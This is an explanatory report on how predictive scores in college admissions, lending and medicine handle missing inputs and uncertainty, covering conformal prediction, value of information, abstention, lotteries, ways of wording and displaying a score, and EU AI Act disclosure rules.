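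This kind of mistake seems to have been common at Dartmouth College. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, estimate that reporting test scores raised the chance of admission for high-achieving, less advantaged applicants from 2.9% to 10.2%, and multiplied it by 2.4 for high-achieving applicants who were the first in their family to attend college. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Test-Optional Policies and Disadvantaged Students*, reports that the study covers two years in which Dartmouth required tests (2017 and 2018) and two in which it didn't (2021 and 2022), and that disadvantaged students with scores above 1400 could benefit substantially from submitting them.

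Dartmouth's admissions officers judge a score against the applicant's background, so a score below the college's average can still count in favour of someone from a poor school. Applicants who compared their scores only with the average would have withheld scores that could have got them in. EconoFact's *Did Dartmouth researchers find that a test optional policy reduced its admission* (2024) cautions that the result may not hold at other colleges.

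Evidence from a wider set of colleges is more mixed. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) found that underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates after tests became optional. But those colleges did enrol more students with high grades and lower test scores, particularly first-generation and lower-income students. The two studies are compatible, because making tests optional can help students with scores that would have hurt their applications and still harm students who withhold a score that would have helped.

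Applicants as a whole seem to withhold scores strategically. The EduLedger's *Test-Optional Policies Failed to Boost Underrepresented Student Applications to Elite Colleges* reports that the average submitted SAT score rose from 1238 to 1284 between 2019 and 2020. It also reports that students' decisions depended partly on whether their classmates submitted scores, so a missing score may reflect the school's advice as much as the student's result.

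A college's rule for missing scores also affects who withholds them. If the college fills in the average submitted score, every applicant who scored below that average gains by withholding, and the filled-in value becomes too generous. If it treats every missing score as a bad result, it penalises applicants who couldn't reach a test centre. The college could reduce the number of applicants who mistakenly withhold a score, which imputation cannot do, by explaining how it reads scores and when one is likely to help.

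### Wider ranges for people with fewer known inputs

A score by itself doesn't show that the model had less information about one person than another. Conformal prediction is a way to add this. It replaces a single prediction with a range or a set of possible outcomes, and it guarantees how often the range will contain the actual outcome. A college could use it to predict first-year grades as follows:

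1. Train a model on some past students and set 99 others aside.
2. Predict the grades of those 99 and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which might be 0.4 grade points.
4. Give a new student with a prediction of 3.2 a range from 2.8 to 3.6.

If the new student comes from the same population as the 99, the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the range has at least a 90% probability of containing the actual grade. This holds even if the model is poor, although the ranges will then be wide.

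The guarantee is an average over all students. Suppose 900 of 1,000 students have complete records and the ranges are right for 93% of them, while the other 100 have gaps in their records and the ranges are right for only 63%. The overall rate is exactly 90%, so the college has met its guarantee, even though the ranges are wrong for more than a third of the students with gaps.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, show that this happens when an important input is missing. In a simple case, the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with standard deviation *σ*. Suppose one input with weight *β* is missing, and that its standard deviation among people with the same known inputs is *τ*. If all these quantities follow a normal distribution, the shortest range with 90% coverage has a width of

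2 × 1.645 × √(*β*²*τ*² + *σ*²).

With *σ* and *τ* both equal to 1, the width is 3.3 if nothing is missing, 3.7 if the missing input has a weight of 0.5, and 7.4 if it has a weight of 2. The right width therefore depends on which input is missing, and one missing input with a large weight can increase it more than several with small weights.

Zaffran and colleagues' remedy is to create the same gaps in the cases set aside for calibration. If a new student has no mathematics grade, the college deletes the mathematics grades of its calibration students, predicts their results again and uses the new, larger errors to set the new student's range. Zaffran and colleagues prove that this gives the promised coverage for each pattern of gaps if values are missing completely at random. They tested it on 28,855 trauma patients, predicting the level of platelets (cells that help blood to clot) on arrival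 at hospital. The adjusted ranges came closer to 90% coverage for each pattern and were shorter on average. They also argue that it is unfair for a patient to get a less reliable range because a device failed or someone forgot to fill in a form.

Deleting scores doesn't fully imitate withholding them, because students who withhold a score differ from students whose score the analyst deleted. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the people whose values are actually missing. In theory this works for any cause of missingness, but the analyst has to estimate the weights, and errors in them can reduce coverage.

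Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, avoid imputation and let the width of the prediction interval depend on which inputs are missing. They guarantee coverage across all people who lack a given input, such as all students without a mathematics grade, but only approximately for each full combination of missing inputs. They tested the method on predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 300 inputs and 50 patterns of missing inputs. On average, coverage fell short of the 90% target by less than half a percentage point. Coverage was below 85% for a few patterns that had appeared only once or twice in the calibration data, so the intervals are still least reliable for people with an unusual combination of missing inputs.

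Rare patterns are less of a problem when whole documents are missing, because there are fewer combinations. A file with four kinds of document has only 15 patterns with at least one present, so a college could calibrate each pattern separately. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) uses this approach for models that combine several streams of data, such as images and text. The method also reports how little evidence each stream contributed, to help users see what to collect. But an absent stream contributes no evidence, so these figures can't show which of two absent documents would be more useful.

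For a yes-or-no outcome, the range becomes a set containing one answer or both. Among applicants with a score of 0.30, a set containing only "refused" would be right for just 70%, so a 90% guarantee within that group requires including both answers. For those with a weak letter, "refused" alone is enough.

If an input is missing for everyone, conformal prediction can't identify the people affected. In the pool where letters decide every result and the college admits 90%, the set "admitted" meets the 90% coverage target but is wrong for exactly the applicants with bad letters.

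### What a missing input is worth

The value of information is how much an institution can expect a decision to improve if it learns a fact first. To calculate it, someone has to assign a value to each possible result. Suppose a college is deciding which applicants to advance to a final round. Advancing an applicant it will eventually admit is worth +1, advancing one it will refuse is worth −1, and not advancing an applicant is worth 0. Advancing an applicant with probability *p* of admission is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so the college should advance an applicant only if *p* is above 0.5.

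Without the letter, an applicant with a score of 0.30 would be worth −0.40 if advanced, so the college stops there and gets 0. With the letter, it advances the 40% who have strong letters, and each is worth 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. It still doesn't advance the others. The letter is therefore worth

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08 per applicant.

Reading the letter is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than 0.08 in the same units. Knowing the final result in advance would be worth 0.30, the most any information could be worth, and the letter provides about a quarter of that.

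More training cases are worth nothing for this decision. The five models without letters gave scores between 0.28 and 0.32, and extra data would only bring them closer to 0.30, so no score would cross 0.5 and the decision would stay the same. More training cases can be valuable for other applicants, though. Five models gave an applicant from a country that is rare in the training data scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.60. If each model is equally likely to be right, finding out which one is right is worth 0.04, because there is a one in five chance that the correct score is 0.60 and the college should advance the applicant.

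The result also depends on the stakes. If a right applicant were worth +3 instead of +1, the college would advance everyone in the group if it read nothing, for an average gain of 0.20. Reading the letter would let it leave out applicants with weak letters, avoiding an average loss of 0.60 on each. Averaged over the whole group, this would add 0.36 per applicant, more than four times as much as before.

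These calculations require the college to know how letters relate to admission. If its data include no past letters, it first has to collect letters for a random sample of old files, as in the test for a missing input. This sample improves every later decision, so it can be worth more than its value for any single applicant.

### Choosing what to request next

Institutions rarely need every missing document from everyone. In the earlier example, half of the applicants with strong letters also have an excellent essay and a 90% chance of admission, while the other half have a 30% chance. Suppose that no essay could raise the chance of an applicant with a weak letter above 50%, and that reading each document subtracts 0.05 from the net value. Reading both documents for everyone has a net value of 0.06 per applicant. Reading essays only after a strong letter raises this to 0.09, because the college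 skips essays that can't change its decision.

In computer science, the problem of choosing which missing input to obtain is called active feature acquisition or dynamic feature selection. Most work on it concerns medical tests. A greedy method picks the input with the largest expected benefit at each step. Other methods use reinforcement learning to plan several steps ahead, which matters if one test is useful only in combination with another.

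Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues describe a method that works with a model already in use. For each input that could be obtained next, it estimates how close the new prediction would be to the one the model would give with all inputs. It then subtracts a penalty if auxiliary models disagree, and divides the result by the cost of the input. Its accuracy was competitive with that of specialised alternatives on five datasets of records and three of images.

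They also warn that an additional input doesn't always improve the prediction. A model with 20 inputs may have to handle over a million combinations of known and missing inputs. If it is trained to do well on average, it can do worse on a particular combination than a model built for that combination alone.

Hospitals need to compare such methods before using them on patients, but they usually have only old records, which cover some tests much better than others. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) gives an example in which doctors have taken spinal fluid mainly from patients at high risk of Alzheimer's disease. A model therefore has few cases from which to learn what the result means for other patients, and its predictions for them after the test look uncertain. An evaluation based on total uncertainty would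 then make it seem that the test adds little information.

Suppose that, given the few available cases, a positive result is equally likely to mean a 60% or a 100% chance of the disease. The average chance is 80%, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The entropy is 0.97 bits at 60% and 0 at 100%, which averages 0.49 bits. The remaining 0.23 bits or so comes from the shortage of past cases and would disappear with enough of them. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the error in the usual evaluation equals this epistemic part, and they remove the error by averaging the entropy over many plausible models.

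In simulations with known true answers, the correction reduced the error and ranked the competing methods at least as well as before. On records of intensive-care patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, it again reduced the error but did not improve the ranking. Kobayashi and colleagues think the corrections weren't precise enough to change the order. A hospital needs the ranking to choose which test to order, so the practical benefit is still unproven. The correction also suits a long-term plan better than an immediate decision, because a doctor who has to use today's model still faces the extra 0.23 bits. The method also assumes that values are missing at random given facts recorded for everyone, which would fail if doctors ordered tests because of symptoms they didn't record.

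### When to give no score

Abstention means that the model gives no score and passes the case on. Traditional rules use only aleatoric uncertainty, on the assumption that there are enough past cases to ignore epistemic uncertainty. Under a Bayesian rule, the model abstains when the total uncertainty exceeds a limit based on the penalty for abstaining. For example, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no prediction and 0.2 for abstaining, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%, so whenever the score it would have given is between 20% and 80%.

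This rule defers many cases that nobody could predict better. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, therefore propose abstaining only when epistemic uncertainty is high. They define epistemic uncertainty as the model's expected regret, which is its expected extra loss over the best possible model with the same inputs. With squared error, this equals the variance of the scores across plausible models, which an ensemble can estimate. In 3,000 simulated trials at each of several sample sizes, their rule had the lowest regret on the cases it accepted. The result supports their mathematics, but they haven't yet tested the rule on real data.

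The table applies both rules to admissions, with a limit of 0.15 for total uncertainty and 0.01 for epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainties are variances.

| Applicant | Total uncertainty | Epistemic estimate | Rule based on total uncertainty | Rule based on epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.30, letter missing | 0.21 | 0.0002 | Abstains | Gives a score |
| Score of 0.30, few similar past applicants | 0.21 | 0.047 | Abstains | Abstains |
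| Score of 0.50, result depends on a fair coin | 0.25 | Almost 0 | Abstains | Gives a score |

The epistemic rule is right to give a score in the coin case, because an officer who took over the file could do no better. But it also scores the applicant with the missing letter, even though an officer could open the letter. It does this because regret is defined relative to the best model with the same inputs, which also lacks the letter. The rule based on total uncertainty does refer this applicant to an officer, but only because it refers everyone whose result is uncertain.

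A college that wants to abstain when inputs are missing needs a rule that refers to those inputs directly. It could withhold the score whenever a listed document is absent, or whenever the estimated value of obtaining the document exceeds the cost. In the example, the second rule would withhold the applicant's score if reading the letter costs less than 0.08. The college has to estimate that value from cases where the document was available, because it can't be inferred from the spread of the models' scores.

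Abstention also requires someone who has the missing fact or can get it, and people vary widely in how well they use such facts. If nobody can find out more, the person being scored waits longer for the same decision. This burden can fall unevenly, because people with incomplete records will wait most often.

### Drawing lots among close cases

Suppose a college has 40 places in its final round and 100 applicants with nearly the same score. It could admit those whose scores are higher by a fraction of a point, but another equally accurate model might rank them differently. A lottery would give all 100 the same chance instead of basing admission on meaningless differences in score.

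A lottery also prevents the same small error from excluding someone everywhere. If ten lenders use the same score and the same cut-off, a borrower just below the line gets ten refusals. If each lender instead gave borrowers near the line a separate 50% chance, the borrower would have a 99.9% chance of at least one offer. A lender that approves some doubtful borrowers at random also learns whether such people repay, which it can't learn from those it refuses.

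The main objection to a lottery is that it ignores information the college could obtain. If the 100 applicants all have a score of 0.30, drawing 40 at random would advance about 12 whom the college will eventually admit. Reading the letters and advancing the 40 applicants with strong ones would raise this to about 24. A lottery is as good a choice as further review only if the remaining differences are due to chance or finding out more is too expensive.

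A random procedure can also be hard to justify to the people who lose. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) note that when lenders deliberately introduce randomness to learn, two people with similar records may get different results, which could breach European non-discrimination law in some circumstances. They add that random refusals may be unacceptable in criminal justice, employment and essential financial services. They also cite research suggesting that people's views of a random procedure depend partly on how familiar it is. An announced draw for school places may therefore seem fairer than a hidden random number in a loan decision.

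Any lottery also needs a boundary, and an applicant just outside it can complain as much as one just below an ordinary cut-off. Making the chance of selection rise gradually with the score would make the boundary less abrupt. The case for lotteries is strongest when the scores are close, the staff have used all the information they can reasonably get, and the institution states the odds in advance.

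### Who is most often missing data

Data are missing more often for some groups than for others. Lee, Padh and colleagues point out that lenders often have less data about groups that banks have excluded in the past. A refused loan produces no repayment record, so exclusion can prolong the lack of data that helped cause it. In medicine, Zaffran and colleagues note that hospitals measure different things, so the gaps in a patient's data may depend on their city and, through it, on their social and economic position. At Dartmouth, disadvantaged applicants withheld test scores that would have helped them.

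Lenders say that people with little borrowing history have thin credit files. Suppose that borrowers with full files and borrowers with thin files both repay 80% of the time. Using the full files, a lender can split those borrowers into two equal groups, with repayment rates of 95% and 65%. It can't split the borrowers with thin files, so it gives them all a score of 80%. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both kinds of borrower. But if the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, it approves half of the borrowers with full files and none of those with thin files, even though half of the borrowers with thin files may be just as reliable as those it approves.

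Lee, Padh and colleagues propose that lenders approve loans more readily when the model is uncertain because it has seen few similar borrowers. They tested this exploration on simulated data, where it improved measures of fairness between groups without reducing the lender's overall return. The method mainly addresses a shortage of past cases. If the files of a whole group contain little information, lending to more of its members will give a more precise estimate of the share who repay, but it won't show which members will. To predict that, the lender needs other inputs, such as rent payment records or bank statements.

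Collecting such inputs would narrow the gap in accuracy, but its effect on approvals depends on the lender's standard. Suppose new records divide the borrowers with thin files in the example into the same two groups of 95% and 65%. A lender that requires 90% would then approve half of them instead of none, while one that requires 75% would approve half instead of all. New inputs can also help less than expected if they are missing for the same people, as bank statements are for those without a bank account. An institution that asks for more documents should therefore check who can supply them and whether predictions improve for the people whose files were thinnest.

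## How should the uncertainty in a score be communicated?

The clearest way to present a score is to give the observed rate among similar past cases, the relevant facts the model lacked, and which of those facts the reader could still look up. A number alone doesn't show the source of the uncertainty, because the same 30% can result from chance, from a letter the model didn't read, or from a shortage of past cases. Wording also matters, because people tend to associate "90% sure" with knowledge and "90% chance" with luck. The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of many scoring systems to disclose the systems' accuracy and limits, but as of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply.

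### Five ways to display one score

Suppose a college's model has no access to recommendation letters and gives an applicant a score of 30%. Last year the college admitted 60 of the 200 applicants with similar scores. It admits 60% of those with strong letters and 10% of those with weak ones, as in the earlier example.

| Format | What the officer sees | Uncertainty it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
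| Single probability | 30% | Total uncertainty about the result | Where the uncertainty comes from, and how many past cases support the number |
| Pool with its observed rate | 60 of 200 similar applicants admitted | Total uncertainty, clearly about a group | Differences between the people in the pool, and the reasons for them |
| Interval | 24–36% | Learning error from the limited number of past cases | The missing letter and chance in the decision |
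| Set of possible outcomes | "Admitted or refused" | Whether the total uncertainty exceeds a limit | How likely each outcome is, and why |
| Sentence | "Probably refused, but a strong letter would change this" | Whatever the writer chooses to mention | The size of the uncertainty, unless the sentence includes numbers |

The interval is the easiest of these to misread. With 200 past applicants, the standard error of a 30% rate is about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. Once someone has read the letter, the rate is either 60% or 10%, both well outside that interval, but an officer might think the interval contains the applicant's own chance.

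An interval can describe either the estimate or the outcome. For example, a model might predict a first-year grade of 3.2, with a range of 3.15 to 3.25 for the average of all students with the same inputs and 2.8 to 3.6 for one student's actual grade. The first range reflects only learning error and shrinks as data accumulate, while the second also reflects chance and missing inputs. Readers who see only "3.2, with a 95% range" have to guess which range it is.

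Even an interval for the estimate usually leaves out part of the learning error, as the ovarian cancer study showed. Barreñada and colleagues point out that analysts can calculate and plot the uncertainty from sample size, but that other sources, such as modelling choices, mostly remain invisible. They also note that a narrow range can still matter if it includes the threshold for action. If doctors recommend surgery at a risk of 10% or more, a range of 8–12% leaves the decision open, whereas every value in the wider range of 30–60% favours surgery.

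Some methods, such as conformal prediction, produce a set of possible outcomes. These sets are not very informative when only two outcomes are possible. With a 90% target, applicants with scores of 15% and 85% would both get the set "admitted or refused". Sets are more useful when there are many possibilities. If a model narrows six diagnoses to two, a doctor can order the test that distinguishes them. But the set doesn't show whether two diagnoses remain because the scan is ambiguous, because nobody ran a blood test or because the training data included few similar patients.

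Unlike purely numerical formats, words can name the source of the uncertainty, but they are a poor substitute for numbers. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) reviews earlier research and reports that people's interpretation of a "likely" diagnosis depends on how common and how serious the disease is. It also varies between listeners, such as doctors and the parents of small children.

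### Why the admissions researchers recommended pools

Lee and colleagues, who built the 2023 admissions model, proposed sorting applicants by score into ten equal pools and showing officers only each applicant's pool and its predicted admission rate. Officers would also learn that every pool contains both qualified and unqualified applicants. Lee and colleagues advised against showing a probability for each applicant.

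Their main reason was that, in the sorted pool described earlier, no individual applicant has the 90% chance that the score suggests. They thought individual probabilities would give officers a false idea of what the model could do. They wanted the pools to organise the reading and help keep officers from overlooking qualified applicants.

Officers need the rates because pool numbers alone can be misleading. In an illustration by Lee and colleagues, the college admits 50% of the top pool but only 20% of the next, so a step of one pool can mean a large difference there and might mean almost none elsewhere on the scale. They also checked the pools separately for women and for underrepresented minorities, and found correlations of 0.996 and 0.985 respectively between predicted and observed rates. But a correlation would be just as high if every prediction were double the true rate, so officers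 should see the observed rate.

Pooling also makes predictions less accurate. Suppose half of the top pool have scores of 35% and the other half have scores of 65%, and that both scores are calibrated. Reporting a rate of 50% for everyone in the pool gives an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.2275 for the individual scores. Pooling can also exaggerate small differences between applicants near a boundary. If the top pool starts at a score of 30% and the pool below it has a rate of 20%, two applicants with scores of 29% and 31% would appear with rates of 20% and 50%.

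An individual score and a pool both describe a group, but a percentage next to someone's name looks like a fact about that person. The argument for pools is that a display such as "60 of 200 similar applicants" makes the group explicit.

One objection is that a pool number, too, can look like a fact about the person. In a later admissions cycle, officers saw a number from 1 to 10 beside each application, which Lee, Alvero and colleagues describe as a coarse signal for directing attention. A "7" could easily be mistaken for a mark of seven out of ten or a 70% chance of admission. In the test data for the 2023 model, the university admitted 11.7% of applicants, so the admission rates of the ten equal-sized pools must add up to 117%. If the rates rise from pool to pool, the three pools above the seventh have higher rates than it does, so the seventh pool's rate can be at most a quarter of 117%,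 or about 29%.

On average, officers in that cycle were not strongly influenced by which of two deciles they saw, but this doesn't show that they understood what a decile meant. Lee and colleagues suggested that future work could explain to staff how the pools are made and why an applicant is in a particular pool. Such an explanation could make staff either less or more likely to read the pool as a verdict on the applicant. "Pool 3, because of low grades" sounds more like a judgement than "Pool 3" does, unless the explanation also mentions the letters.

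### "90% sure" and "90% chance"

People distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty when they speak. Fox and Ulkumen observed in 2011 that phrases such as "I am 90% sure" usually express a lack of knowledge, while "I think there's a 90% chance" usually expresses randomness. It sounds natural to say "I am 75% sure that the Amazon is longer than the Nile", but odd to say "I am 75% sure that a fair coin will land heads at least ...".

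Ülkümen and colleagues tested this in several studies. They first collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from two years of New York Times articles. Of these, 361 used "sure", "confident" or "certain", and 604 used likelihood words ("chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability"). Speakers used likelihood words in 71% of predictions, compared with about 45% of statements about the past or present. They used them in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, 79% of those based on trends or facts, and 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source.

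The figure for calculations suggests that most people would describe a model's output as "a 30% chance of admission", since the output is the result of a calculation. That wording fits the lottery pool, where only luck remains, but is less suitable when the answer depends largely on a letter that is already in the building. "The model is 30% sure" wrongly suggests that the model has examined the applicant's full case and formed a belief about it.

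In another study, 154 students chose between "sure" and "chance" for events such as earning a certain grade average. They were more likely to choose "sure" for events they considered knowable and "chance" for events they considered random. These effects were small, about 3 and 2 percentage points respectively for each point on a seven-point scale. The probability students gave an event made a large difference. They chose "sure" for 62% of the events they rated above 50%, and for only 32% of the rest. The choice of words therefore doesn't reliably reveal which kind of uncertainty a speaker has in mind.

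Listeners also notice the distinction. Participants read, for example, that Colin was 70% sure he would win a poker tournament, while Shane thought there was a 70% chance he would win. They decided which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. On average, the 105 participants in the main analysis matched 7.8 out of 10 such pairs as the researchers had predicted. Guessing would give an average of 5.

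None of this research tested the wording of a model's score. Ülkümen and colleagues excluded newspaper statements that came from a machine or prediction algorithm, and their experiments used English phrases and mostly American students. Readers might interpret "70% chance" differently if they know software produced it.

### Does the display change what people do?

The wording of a question can change which evidence people use. In an experiment by Ülkümen and colleagues, 299 students estimated how likely it was that a friend called Tom had worn a cap to a lecture the day before. Each student was given a vague or fairly clear memory of having seen Tom, and was told that he wore a cap either a few times a week or almost every day. Some then completed the sentence "I am __% sure", and others "I'd say there is a __% chance".

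The two groups gave similar numbers overall. But the clarity of the memory affected students more if they completed the "sure" sentence, and Tom's habits affected them more if they completed the "chance" sentence. These interactions were modest, explaining about 3% and 4% of the variation in the answers. They suggest that asking an admissions officer "How sure are you?" may draw attention to the individual file, while asking "What is the chance?" may draw attention to the usual rate.

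The cap experiment gave people separate evidence about the two kinds of uncertainty, but not a score with separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates, so it can't show whether displaying those estimates would improve decisions or trust. Such a display could also discourage an officer from reading a letter that is missing from the model's data, because an ensemble counts the effect of the missing letter as aleatoric uncertainty.

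Thinking in frequencies seems to reduce some errors. Fox and Ulkumen review studies in which people were less likely to rate a combination of two events as more probable than one of them alone when they judged how often something happens instead of its probability in a single case. People also gave more weight to background rates when a problem appeared to be one of many similar cases. These findings support wording such as "60 of 200 similar applicants". But thinking in frequencies also encourages people to treat the remaining uncertainty as chance, so the display should also mention the letter.

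Drawing attention to missing knowledge could harm the people whose records are incomplete, because people often avoid options they know less about. In one experiment, people can bet on drawing a red or a black ball from one of two urns. One holds 50 of each colour, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people strongly prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on, although they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second. Fox and Ulkumen describe later work in which this preference shrank or disappeared when separate groups priced bets on one urn each. People therefore seem to dislike missing knowledge mainly when they can compare it with something better known.

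Suppose a lender's screen shows two borrowers who both have an 8% risk of default, one labeled "full file" and the other "limited information." A loan officer may prefer the first for no good reason. If the screen also lists what to request, such as two months of bank statements, the second borrower has a way to resolve the doubt.

It is risky to leave reviewers to work out when a score is unreliable. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite research by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. They also cite a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. These findings concern reliance on an algorithm's advice rather than the display of its uncertainty, but they suggest that showing people a number does not ensure they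 will use it well.

### A note to accompany a score

If the college had readers grade the letters of all 200 similar applicants from last year, it could send the applicant with a score of 30% the following note.

| Part of the note | Wording |
|---|---|
| Target | This score predicts whether the college will offer the applicant a place this year. It does not predict how well the applicant would do here. |
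| Observed rate | Last year the college admitted 60 of 200 applicants with similar scores (30%). With a group of this size, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 24% and 36%. |
| Inputs the model lacked | The model had grades, test results and activities. It did not have recommendation letters, essays or interview reports. |
| What could change the assessment | Among the 200 similar applicants, 80 had strong letters and the college admitted 48 of them (60%). The other 120 had weak letters and the college admitted 12 (10%). This applicant's letters are in the file. |
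| What may remain uncertain | Officers sometimes disagree about the same file, and the number of places may change. |
| Use | Read the letters before making a decision. Do not refuse the applicant because of this score. |

The note accompanying a score should begin with what the score predicts, because a reader may otherwise take the score as a measure of merit. A hospital should specify whether "complication" includes a mild infection, and a lender should define default, for example as three missed payments within two years.

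The number of similar cases matters as much as the rate. If the college had admitted 3 of only 10 similar applicants, the rate would still be 30%, but its standard error would be about 14 percentage points. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model might withhold a prediction when it has the equivalent of fewer than 10 patients to base it on. A college that shows the score anyway should at least state that few past applicants resembled this one.

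The list of missing inputs should be short. Nobody can list every relevant fact about a person, and a long disclaimer repeated on every file gives an officer little help with a particular one. The college should focus on facts that it knows, or has good reason to believe, could change the decision. If it has never measured the effect of letters, it should state that in the note rather than invent rates. It should also state whether a letter missing from the score's inputs is already in the file or has to be requested.

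After reading a strong letter, the officer should replace the 30% rate with 60%, rather than add the letter's effect to a general impression of the file. The 60% rate comes from only 80 applicants, so its standard error is about 5.5 percentage points.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes its main disclosure duties on the organisations that supply "high-risk" systems ("providers"). Examples of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include systems that determine access to education, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

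Providers will have to supply instructions to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which incorporates the amendments made in July 2026, lists what the instructions must contain. Among other things, they must give:

- the system's purpose and the limits of its performance;
- its expected accuracy, the measures used to assess it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
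- its performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate;
- specifications for the input data, when appropriate;
- information that helps deployers interpret the output, where applicable;
- the arrangements for human oversight.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page likewise says that the instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 does not explicitly require a list of relevant inputs that the model lacks, or separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A provider that knows its admissions model receives no letters would arguably have to disclose this as a limit on performance. But the instructions describe the system as a whole and go to the college rather than the applicant, so the college would still have to put the relevant warning where officers see each score.

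People affected by certain decisions have a separate right, under RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused applicant could therefore learn that a score played a part, but the article doesn't specifically require the deployer to give an estimate of the score's uncertainty.

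The duties on providers were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and credit, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules.

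The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86, the right to an explanation, among the exceptions to the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much use anyone can make of the right before then.

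The amended text applies to high-risk systems already in use before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model without the new instructions, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

Providers also lack most of the official technical standards that would help them comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest.
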